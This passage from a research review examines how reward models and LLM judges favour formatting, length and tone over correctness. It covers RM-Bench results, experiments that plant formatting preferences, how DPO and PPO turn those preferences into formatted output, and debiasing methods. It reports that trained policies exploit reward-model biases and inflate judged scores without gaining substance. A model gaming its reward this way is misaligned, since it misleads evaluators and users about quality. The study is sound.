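Earlier tests often did the opposite by accident. RewardBench, one of the first benchmarks for reward models, checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the benchmark's maths questions, the better answer often puts the final result in a box, while the worse one puts it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could score well by recognising the box.

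### Crossing correctness with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from style. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with an error, and people checked both. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer has "quantum entanglement" in place of "quantum superposition". For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. In safety, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that only sounds alarming, and the worse answer does the opposite.

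Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
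| **Correct, detailed with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that judges only content should do about equally well at all three levels. One that favors length or markdown will do well on Easy pairs, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and badly on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is.

The Hard score averages three types of pair, so it measures the combined effect of length, detail and markdown. Two of the types set a short correct answer against a long wrong one. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the wrong answers with markdown average 489. Only the third type compares detailed plain text with detailed markdown, and even those versions differ in content. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the markdown without changing anything else, but in safety the correct answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, a much larger drop than removing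 the symbols can explain. The markdown version of the Schrödinger answer describes the atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, which the plain version leaves out.

### Reward models from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
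| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the best average of all the models, but it did slightly worse than guessing on Hard pairs, as did most of the top 20. OffsetBias did better on Hard pairs than FsfairX, the model it is based on, especially in chat, where OffsetBias was 39% accurate and FsfairX was 19% accurate.

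By contrast, SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, seems to have slightly favored answers in a plainer style. In chat, it was right in 80% of Hard pairs and 73% of Easy ones.

The results also depend on what was wrong with the worse answer. Skywork-Reward's accuracy on Hard pairs was 34% in chat, 28% in maths and 31% in code. The overall figure of 46.6% is the average of the four subjects, so accuracy in safety must have been about 93%. A richer style often led the model to prefer an answer with a factual error or a bug, but rarely led it to prefer instructions for a bank robbery over a refusal.

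The chat figures give a rough estimate of how much style affected this model's choices. With styles matched, it chose the correct answer 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. On Hard pairs the odds were about 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The richer style therefore changed the odds by a factor of about 8, when a factor of 4 would have cancelled the advantage of being correct.

Liu and colleagues also tested four 13-billion-parameter reward models that differ mainly in their preference data. Each learned from 60,000 pairs.

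| Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |

This is good evidence that preference data affects how much a reward model relies on style, because the models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of data. The model trained on arena votes scored the wrong answer higher in about 85% of Hard pairs. Its accuracy was also close to chance when the styles matched, so it had learned little about correctness that could have offset its reliance on style. The votes may have led it to reward length more than markdown, since length was the stronger predictor in the arena's regressions.

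### Newer reward models

These scores are two years old, and some newer papers publish only an average over RM-Bench's three levels, which doesn't show whether a model ignores style or depends on it. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, gives only the average for each subject. In the 2024 results, SOLAR averaged 64.8% and a reward model called BTRM averaged 64.9%, but SOLAR scored 69.4% on Hard pairs and BTRM 34.5%.

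Zhou and colleagues' comparison of two Skywork reward models, which also added formatting to the worse answer, is better evidence of progress. The newer model's preference changed less than half as often as the older one's, which suggests that reward models have become less sensitive to formatting but are still affected by it.

Correcting an existing reward model seems to involve a trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier methods for removing biases raised accuracy on Hard pairs but lowered it on Easy ones, and proposes adjusting individual neurons to avoid this loss. But a lower Easy score isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a model that relied on style to get Easy pairs right should miss some of them once it stops rewarding style. Falling accuracy on Normal pairs would be more worrying, because style can't help there.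 The neuron method slightly lowered FsfairX's accuracy on Hard pairs, so it probably did little to reduce that model's reliance on style.

### Polished wrong solutions in mathematics

LLM judges did much better in a 2026 test of whether presentation can lead them to choose a wrong solution. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* used 500 school-level maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Llama 3.3 rewrote the incorrect solution in textbook format and the correct one in a plain style. The judges then had to say which was correct.

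In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The correct solution gets 290 pears and 490 fruits in two plain lines. The wrong one gets 90 pears and 290 fruits under the headings "Define variables", "Calculate pears" and "Total fruits", with a boxed answer at the end.

Besides adding markdown, Llama converted the numbers and calculations to LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and labelled every step. LaTeX may suggest expertise in a way that bullet points don't. But the labels could also make the wrong answer less likely to be preferred, because putting the heading "Calculate pears" above a result of 90 makes it easier to notice that George should have more pears than bananas.

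The study tried four procedures. The first used a standard prompt, and the second added a warning that a beautifully formatted answer can still be wrong. In the other two, the judge gave a verdict, either received a critique of it from a small model trained to detect bias or wrote its own, and then decided again. The table shows how many of the 500 wrong solutions each judge accepted.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Separate critic | Self-critique |
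|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 27 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 46 | 57 | 22 |

With the standard prompt, the judges accepted the polished wrong solution between 2.4% and 8.8% of the time. These figures are upper limits on the effect of formatting, because the study never had the judges compare two plain solutions. Some of the 44 errors by Gemma, a small open model from Google, may be ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

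The warning described the bias in detail but didn't help, possibly because the standard prompt already told judges to focus on correctness and avoid bias. Self-critique halved Gemma's errors, but it isn't clear that it did so by reducing the influence of formatting, since a second look may also help a judge catch mistakes it missed the first time. Claude's errors fell from 12 to 8, which could be chance, and a more general self-critique that didn't mention formatting left 13.

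These judges could work out the answer themselves and were asked to judge only correctness, so their results do not contradict the strong preferences for markdown that other LLM judges showed when content was equal. A judge may use formatting to choose between two correct solutions and still reject a wrong one.

### Studies of tone, length and wording

Three other studies have titles about style beating substance, but none of them tested formatting on its own.

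The most recent study, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a benchmark called SciStyleBench, which contains 600 research ideas from papers at two major machine-learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 variants of each idea. Some change the presentation, for example by making the idea wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others change the substance by removing the support for an idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. No variant is defined by headers, bullets or bold text, so the benchmark has results for tone, length and framing but not for layout.

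Four general-purpose judges preferred a sound, plainly written idea to a weak one with persuasive packaging in an average of 55% of comparisons. This isn't strong evidence that hype works, because a tie counts as a failure and the judges recognised substance in only 50% of the benchmark's other comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst judge, chose the sound idea over the hyped one 1% of the time when it had no background literature. It recognised the stronger idea in only 2% of the other comparisons, so its problem wasn't specific to hype. Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, chose the sound idea 94% of the time.

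Prompting the judges to consider style raised the average only from 55% to 57%, and the warning in the maths test was similarly ineffective. A small model trained to identify the style and generate instructions for the judges on how to discount it raised the average to 90%.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) altered all of one model's answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult Arena questions, in one way at a time. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The model's score fell by 8% when the vocabulary was made repetitive, 13% when each answer had one important fact wrong, 63% when the answers were as concise as possible, and 96% when they were sarcastic.

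Sarcasm and repetitive wording have nothing to do with markdown. The instructions for concise answers did include turning lists into blocks of text, but the published example keeps its headings and lists and mainly loses explanation. The small penalty for factual errors is also weaker evidence of bad judging than it seems. In the example, only one sentence of a long technical answer is changed, to recommend inconsistent data, and the rest is as useful as before, so a judge could reasonably prefer this answer to a much shorter one.

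Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate five qualities separately, and the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict across models. But "style" in their prompt meant varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and they told judges to mark down unnecessary or long lists. If the judges followed that instruction, a heavily bulleted answer would have lost points for style.

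The same paper introduced SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. It shows that a judge can give a model higher scores even when the model's knowledge hasn't improved. After training on preference data, one model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The comparison doesn't measure formatting.

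*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) is the only one of the three studies that used people as main judges alongside LLMs. GPT-4 wrote answers of about 50 or 100 words to 40 general questions, with different numbers of factual errors or with the spelling and grammar mistakes of an English learner. The researchers converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings on the usual 400-point scale.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
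|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which implies a win rate of about 65%. It rated long answers with major errors far below the short correct ones, so extra length could make up for minor errors but not major ones. The experts, who all had at least a master's degree, rated the minor-error answers about level with the short correct ones. The crowd workers preferred the long answers even when the errors were major.

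Fifty extra words can contain useful information, so some of this preference may be reasonable. Still, the study suggests that length alone could easily produce low scores on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the length difference is often much greater.

### How large a gap formatting can reverse

The strongest reversals came from 2024 reward models, and the weakest from LLM judges checking simple maths.

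| Judge | Fault in the worse answer | Chose the worse answer in the richer style |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Factual error in a chat answer | 81% |
| Skywork-Reward | Factual error in a chat answer | 66% |
| Skywork-Reward | Wrong solution to a harder maths problem | 72% |
| Skywork-Reward | Harmful help or a needless refusal | About 7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Wrong solution to a school maths problem | 8.8% |
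| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong solution to a school maths problem | 2.4% |

The first four rows come from RM-Bench and include the effects of length, so markdown's share could be small. A score for pairs of detailed answers, one plain and one in markdown, would be a better guide. In the last two rows, the formatted answers also had LaTeX and step labels, and the effect was still small.

How noticeable an error is probably matters more than how serious it is. A wrong word in an explanation of quantum physics makes the answer false, but a reward model that doesn't detect the error can only judge the answer by its style. The two maths results differ partly because RM-Bench has harder problems and its reward models score answers without working through the solution, while the LLM judges had easier problems and could reason about them.

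Zhou and colleagues found reversal rates between these extremes, from 12% to 47% depending on the judge. Their pairs cover more ordinary differences in quality than a single planted error, so their rates are probably the better guide to how often formatting changes a verdict when one answer is moderately better.

Formatting may mislead people more or less than it misleads these judges. RM-Bench tested only reward models, and the maths study tested only LLMs. Wu and Aji's crowd workers often missed factual errors, so a polished layout might well sway readers like them, but that experiment varied only length, language and accuracy, not formatting.

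## How training turns a preference for formatting into formatted output

If a reward model scores formatted answers higher, a policy trained on its scores may format more, whether or not this improves its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding a formatting preference to the training data and tracing its effect on the reward model and then the policy.

### From preference data to the reward model

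They started with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated several answers to each prompt. They chose two answers per prompt whose scores differed by more than one point, which gave 71,600 pairs, and deleted the pairs that contained the pattern under study. Then they added a few matched pairs. For bold text, they took answers that used it, made copies without it, and labelled the bold versions as preferred. They trained reward models on the mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested them on matched pairs like those they had used for off-the-shelf judges.

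| Matched pairs added | Win rate of bold text (bold pairs added) | Win rate of lists (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding bold pairs equal to 0.70% of the data raised the win rate of bold text from 57.5% to 88%. That is about 500 pairs if the percentage refers to all 71,600, and fewer if it refers to what remained after the deletions. The win rate of lists reached 71.5% with only 0.14%, but then levelled off. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%.

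Zhang and colleagues call the 57.5% in the first row a remaining bias, but on a test of this size it could easily be chance. A later reward model, apparently trained the same way, scored 49%.

The reason so few pairs are enough lies in how reward models learn. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

If a reward model gives both versions of a matched pair the same score, the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. Because the content is identical, training can lower the loss only by giving bold text a higher score. Every added pair has this effect, and none of the other pairs counteracts it, because Zhang and colleagues had deleted the ones with bold text.

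In ordinary preference data, formatted answers win some comparisons and lose others, and they also differ from the competing answers in content, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the formatting. The planting experiment therefore shows how little clean evidence is enough to create a preference for formatting, but not how strong a preference ordinary data would create.

They trained another reward model on unmodified UltraFeedback pairs. It chose answers with bold text in 89% of matched pairs and answers with lists in 92.5%, even though fewer than 2% of the answers in the training data contained bold text. So the original data produced a preference at least as strong as the planted one.

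This result also weakens the idea that UltraFeedback's separate quality ratings kept Zephyr from favouring bold text, since this reward model learned from the same ratings. Zephyr and the reward model started from different chat models, and that difference may matter more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of such preferences in the Skywork collection, the training data for the four reward models in their study. They had GPT-4o label each answer in 2,500 pairs as a list or not. When only one answer in a pair was a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

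The annotators may have had good reasons for their choices, but a reward model isn't given those reasons. In pairs like these, choosing the answer with the list matches the annotators' label almost two times out of three, so the rule helps the model predict labels even if lists have no value in themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that preference models can amplify small regularities in their training data in this way. The evidence that they amplify a preference for lists is weak. Their reward models chose the list in far more than 65.5% of matched pairs, but so did the majority of human raters, and the same preference produces a higher win rate when the two answers have the same content.

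### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models in four ways, which differ mainly in how much the policy changes.

In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy and a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pair, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

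These increases are modest. If every answer had a 42.8% chance of containing bold text, whatever the question, and the reward model always scored answers with bold text above those without, the top-scoring answer out of only four would contain bold text 89% of the time. Either the reward model's scores depended mostly on other things, or answers to the same prompt tended to be formatted alike, so that it rarely had both formatted and unformatted answers to choose from.

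The second reason is plausible. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models. They measured whether answers used markdown emphasis, such as bold text. On this measure, answers from the same model differed by 0.07 on average, and answers from different models by 0.24.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the policy. It works on pairs of answers and reduces

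loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, P is the probability that the policy writes an answer, P₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. The formula has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it uses the change in an answer's probability since training began instead of a score. Reducing the loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

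Zhang and colleagues took their DPO labels from the reward models, though DPO can also use labels from people. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores became a pair. In offline DPO, they collected all the pairs before training started. In iterative DPO, they trained on one batch of prompts, had the updated model answer the next batch, and repeated the process. They used three rounds of 20,000 prompts.

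Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples new answers even more often. It adjusts the policy slightly after each batch of scored answers, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues first ran offline DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with four reward models. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. The reward model trained on extra bold pairs led to more bold text, so the reward model's particular preference carried over to the policy.

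The reward model trained without planted pairs also increased formatting, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from its data is not enough. But that model may have been giving higher scores to answers that covered more points. If Llama tended to put such answers in lists, DPO would have produced more lists even if the reward model ignored formatting. Matched pairs can't detect this, because both versions cover the same points.

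For the main comparison, they chose a starting model that rarely used bold text. It was a version of Llama 3 8B that another group, RLHFlow, had trained only to imitate example answers. The last two rows of the table are policies that other groups trained from the same model, using reward models that had learned from larger collections of preference data without planted pairs.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
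|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

This is strong evidence that preference training can create a formatting habit. The starting model almost never used bold text, but after three rounds of iterative DPO it used bold in more than a quarter of its answers. RLHFlow's policy used bold even more, so an ordinary reward model can have the same effect as one with a planted preference. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for Chatbot Arena may be a commercial example of this, but too much about the model changed at once to be sure.

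Win rates on AlpacaEval rose along with the formatting, but the benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, and a version of GPT-4 had strongly preferred bold text in matched pairs. The benchmark's adjustment for length doesn't correct for that preference. Scores on tests with checkable answers changed much less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO, and scores on a programming test stayed within a point of where they began. Some of the gain on AlpacaEval could therefore come from the judge's preference for formatting, though the policies may also have become more helpful in ways that maths and programming tests don't measure.

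### Why repeated sampling produces more formatting

Iterative DPO and PPO added far more bold text than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that methods that keep sampling from the current policy can explore new kinds of answer, so they more efficiently find the ones the reward model scores highly.

The starting rates in the table show how this could work. The starting model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. If that rate were the same for every prompt, only about 2% of prompts would have a bold answer among the five samples, so offline DPO would have few pairs in which the reward model could score a bold answer above a plain one. At 4.2%, the rate after offline DPO, about 19% of prompts would have a bold answer. A method that samples again then has roughly ten times as many chances to reinforce bold text, and even more in the next round.

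At the start, 27% of answers contained lists, so about 79% of prompts would have at least one list among their five answers. Offline DPO therefore had many lists to learn from. This fits the results, in which offline DPO achieved more than half of iterative DPO's increase in lists but only about a seventh of its increase in bold text.

The amount of data seems to matter less than its freshness. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the iterative policy formatted about as much as the offline policy did after 60,000.

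However, sampling can't be the whole explanation. PPO takes new samples far more often than iterative DPO, yet it produced slightly less bold text. OpenRLHF's PPO policy used bold in only 7.9% of its answers. Differences in the reward models, the learning rates and the penalty for drifting probably matter too.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran a related experiment on answer length, varying how many answers PPO reused from a slightly older version of the policy. Reuse should make it harder for a policy to exploit the reward model, but the policies trained with more reuse tended to write longer answers. The reused answers were only a few updates old, though, so this result may not apply to offline DPO, which never trains on answers from the updated policy.

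All these policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiments on larger models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the chatbots people use most.

### What pretraining and instruction data contribute

A model could also format heavily because of what it learned before preference training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They then usually train it to imitate example answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on preferences.

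Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* argues that pretraining on markdown-heavy text gives models a tendency to structure their writing, which later training strengthens or weakens. To test this, Freeburg asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B to each write ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base model produced 28 markdown elements in 8,186 words, and the chat model produced 5 in 9,241 words. The tendency therefore existed before the later training, which in this case reduced it.

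Ten essays per model is a small sample. Elsewhere in the study, the same chat model produced 1.91 markdown elements per 1,000 words when run through an online service, more than three times the rate of the local copy tested here. The difference between the base and chat versions is larger than that, but not by enough to make its exact size very reliable.

Sun and colleagues found little sign of formatting habits in base models. They replaced everything except the markdown in each text with a placeholder, then trained a program to guess which of four models had written it. The program was right 77.7% of the time for chat models but only 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for random guessing. They think this is because base models write mostly plain text.

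The prompts may explain the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues gave their base models prompts from web pages and Freeburg asked for essays. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, proposes a reason the type of prompt would matter. Training data contain stories, conversations and news as well as manuals and guides, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain things. Explanatory documents use more headers and lists than other texts, so even a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would use more of them when asked for an explanation.

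Mahapatra measured 24 style features in the output of 13 models and found that, on average, headers appeared about 169 times as often as in human-written text, and bullet points about 31 times as often. Four of the models had both a base and an instruction-tuned version. With tuning, the average overuse of the 24 features more than doubled in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, rose about thirteenfold in OLMo 1B, and fell by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning does not increase the overuse.

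That conclusion is too strong. The average mixes headers with phrases such as "delve into", and a few extreme features dominate it, so the test could miss even a very large change. The thirteenfold rise was not significant, but this is weak evidence that training had no effect.

RLHFlow's version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only on example answers, used bold text in 0.37% of its answers, while Meta's own chat version used it in about 43% on similar prompts. Both started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't account for the difference.

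Comparisons between companies point the same way, because their models probably learned from broadly similar web text but use different amounts of markdown. When Freeburg gave no instructions about format, GPT-4.1's essays contained 6.27 markdown elements per 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4's 6.15, DeepSeek V3's 1.47 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.96. Those by GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B contained none. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without markdown, 11 of the 12 models used none, which suggests that formatting is a default that models can readily avoid.

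It is harder to say how much of this default comes from example answers and how much from preference training. Qiu and colleagues compared two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages. The families' formatting became markedly different during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers then widened the gap in header use but narrowed the gap in list density. Because the study measured differences between the families, it doesn't show which stage added the most formatting.

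Models can pick up a style from the example answers they are trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and a program could tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the program's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, because the models had become so alike. The program used the whole text, not just the markdown, but a model that learns to imitate ChatGPT's answers will probably pick up their bullets too.

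Preferences can also affect a model indirectly. If preference training led ChatGPT to use more bold text, other developers' models trained on its answers may do the same without any preference training of their own.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, every policy started from the same model, so pretraining and example answers can't explain why some ended up using much more bold text than others. This is good evidence that preference training can add a lot of formatting. How much each training stage contributes to formatting in commercial chatbots is unknown, because companies rarely release the intermediate versions.

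### Separating formatting from quality

Deleting the formatted answers from a reward model's training data stops it from favouring formatting, but wastes a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of the training pairs, mostly because lists are so common.

They compared this with a method from *ODIN*, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues had developed to deal with length. The reward model gets two outputs, called heads. One gives a quality score, Q, and the other a formatting score, F. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer the labeller preferred:

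ranking loss = −log sigmoid[ (Q + F of preferred answer) − (Q + F of other answer) ]

A second loss controls what each head learns. For bold text, it uses the number of bold phrases in each answer:

correlation loss = |correlation(Q, count)| − correlation(F, count)

Correlations run from −1 to 1, so this loss is lowest when Q is uncorrelated with the number of bold phrases and F is perfectly positively correlated with it. Training minimises the ranking loss plus λ times the correlation loss, where the constant λ sets how strictly the heads must separate. If labellers preferred some answers for their bold text, F can account for those preferences, leaving Q to explain the rest.

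For this to work, developers must then throw F away and use Q alone. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly made a slip when they wrote that they use only the formatting head as the reward. By their own definitions, the other head represents quality. A reward model that followed the number of bold phrases would also choose bold text nearly every time, whereas theirs ended up with almost no preference either way. *ODIN*, which shares an author with their paper and whose approach they say they follow, states that only the quality head is used to train the policy.

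Formatting is harder to handle than length because it is often absent. When no answer in a batch of training data contains bold text, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by sorting the pairs according to whether they contained the formatting pattern and skipping the correlation loss for batches without it, a method they call reordering.

The last four columns of the results table show accuracy on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues removed the test pairs in which only one answer had the pattern, so formatting couldn't help.

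| Training | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads for bold, no reordering | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads for bold, reordering | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
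| Two heads for bold and lists, reordering | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Every correction nearly removed the reward model's preference for bold text, but deletion and the two-head method without reordering both lowered accuracy in all four categories. On ordinary chat, the two-head method without reordering did worse than deletion. With reordering, accuracy stayed about the same, except in reasoning, where it rose. The preference for lists was easier to remove because lists were about 20 times as common as bold text. At the weaker of the two λ settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, the two-head method removed most of that preference without reordering or any loss of accuracy.

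These results cover only reward models. Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, which moved Claude and GPT-4 models up and most of the Llama models down, but they don't report training a policy with it. *ODIN* trained policies with a reward model corrected for length. The correction almost eliminated the correlation between score and length, while accuracy on human preferences dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When eight college students compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, they preferred the ones trained with the corrected reward model. The same approach might well work for formatting, but it would need to be tested separately.

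A more basic problem is that the method removes any correlation between formatting and the quality score, even one that reflects real differences in quality. If answers with more bold text are better on average, perhaps because a policy highlights key points on questions it answers well, then a score with no correlation to bold text must be too low for those answers or too high for plain ones. Style control on arena votes has the same weakness.

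### Training on worse answers with added lists

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a different correction, counterfactual data augmentation, which adds new training pairs and keeps the old ones. They took pairs in which neither answer used a list and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer in a more structured form. The preferred answer kept its label, so the new pairs trained the reward model to score it above a structured but worse answer. They made 750 such pairs for structure, added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and continued training their four reward models on the combined data.

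The same recipe worked well for some other features. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, and average RewardBench scores hardly changed. But for structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

The increase could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 14.9. But there was little room to improve, because the reward models already agreed with people about lists far more than about jargon or vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection. After the extra training, the reward models chose lists about 10 points less often, which moved them away from the raters.

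The correction was also fairly weak for the number of pairs involved. Planting about 500 matched pairs had moved another reward model's win rate by some 30 points. One likely reason is that matched pairs differ only in formatting, so a reward model can learn nothing else from them. In the counterfactual pairs, the structured answer was also the worse one, so a reward model could learn to label these pairs correctly from the difference in quality, without lowering its score for lists. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different reward models and training settings.

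The two corrections also have different goals. Zhang and colleagues aim for a win rate of 50%, on the principle that formatting alone should never decide a comparison, while Bharadwaj and colleagues aim for agreement with people. A reward model that chose lists 53% of the time, as in the last row of the table, would be almost fully corrected by the first standard. But if its choices were otherwise unrelated to those of Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, it would disagree with the majority on about 48% of their pairs, compared with 12.6% for uncorrected reward models. The right target depends on whether the raters had a good reason to prefer the lists.

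## Does formatting help readers understand, or only make an answer look careful?

Whether a reward model should share people's preference for lists depends on whether lists help them understand an answer. Formatting may be a reading cue, which helps people find, organise and remember what an answer says. It may instead be an effort signal, which makes an answer look careful without helping anyone understand it. The same formatting can do both, as the bold phrases in the basil answer might.

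### What reading research found

Psychologists tested headings, underlining and bold type on readers decades before chatbots existed. They call these devices signals, which *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* (Lorch, 1989) defines as devices that emphasise parts of a text's content or structure without adding to the content. Researchers usually test a signal by comparing a text with and without it, much as others strip markdown to make a matched pair. But signal researchers measure what readers remember, not which version they like.

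The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues (2018), which combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a review for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, gives the results as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | All signals | Headings, bold words and similar aids in a text |
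|---|---|---|
| Remembering the material | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Reduction in mental effort | 0.25 | – |
| Increase in study time | 0.30 | – |
| Increase in time spent looking at the marked parts | 0.39 | – |

An effect of 0.53 means that about 70% of the people who had signals would remember more than the average person without them. The estimated effect of headings and bold words on memory is larger and comes from 57 comparisons. The estimate of their effect on applying the material comes from only nine, so it is much less certain.

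People who were given signals also studied for longer, which could explain some of the gain. The extra study time probably doesn't explain all of it, because signals improved memory about as much when the material set the pace (0.57) as when learners did (0.53).

This is good evidence that formatting can be a reading cue, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's formatting is a good one. A lesson writer knows what students need to learn and can mark it, whereas a chatbot marks whatever its training has led it to mark, which may not be what the user needs. The learning studies also tested memory, but someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has it on the screen and may only want to find one fact. Lorch lists finding information as one of five possible benefits of signals, alongside attention, easier reading, comprehension and memory, but notes that most experiments had tested only memory. *Multimedia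 Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews, puts signals among the most effective design features. It also concludes that good design matters more for complex material, and less on websites than in lectures, where the audience can't control the pace.

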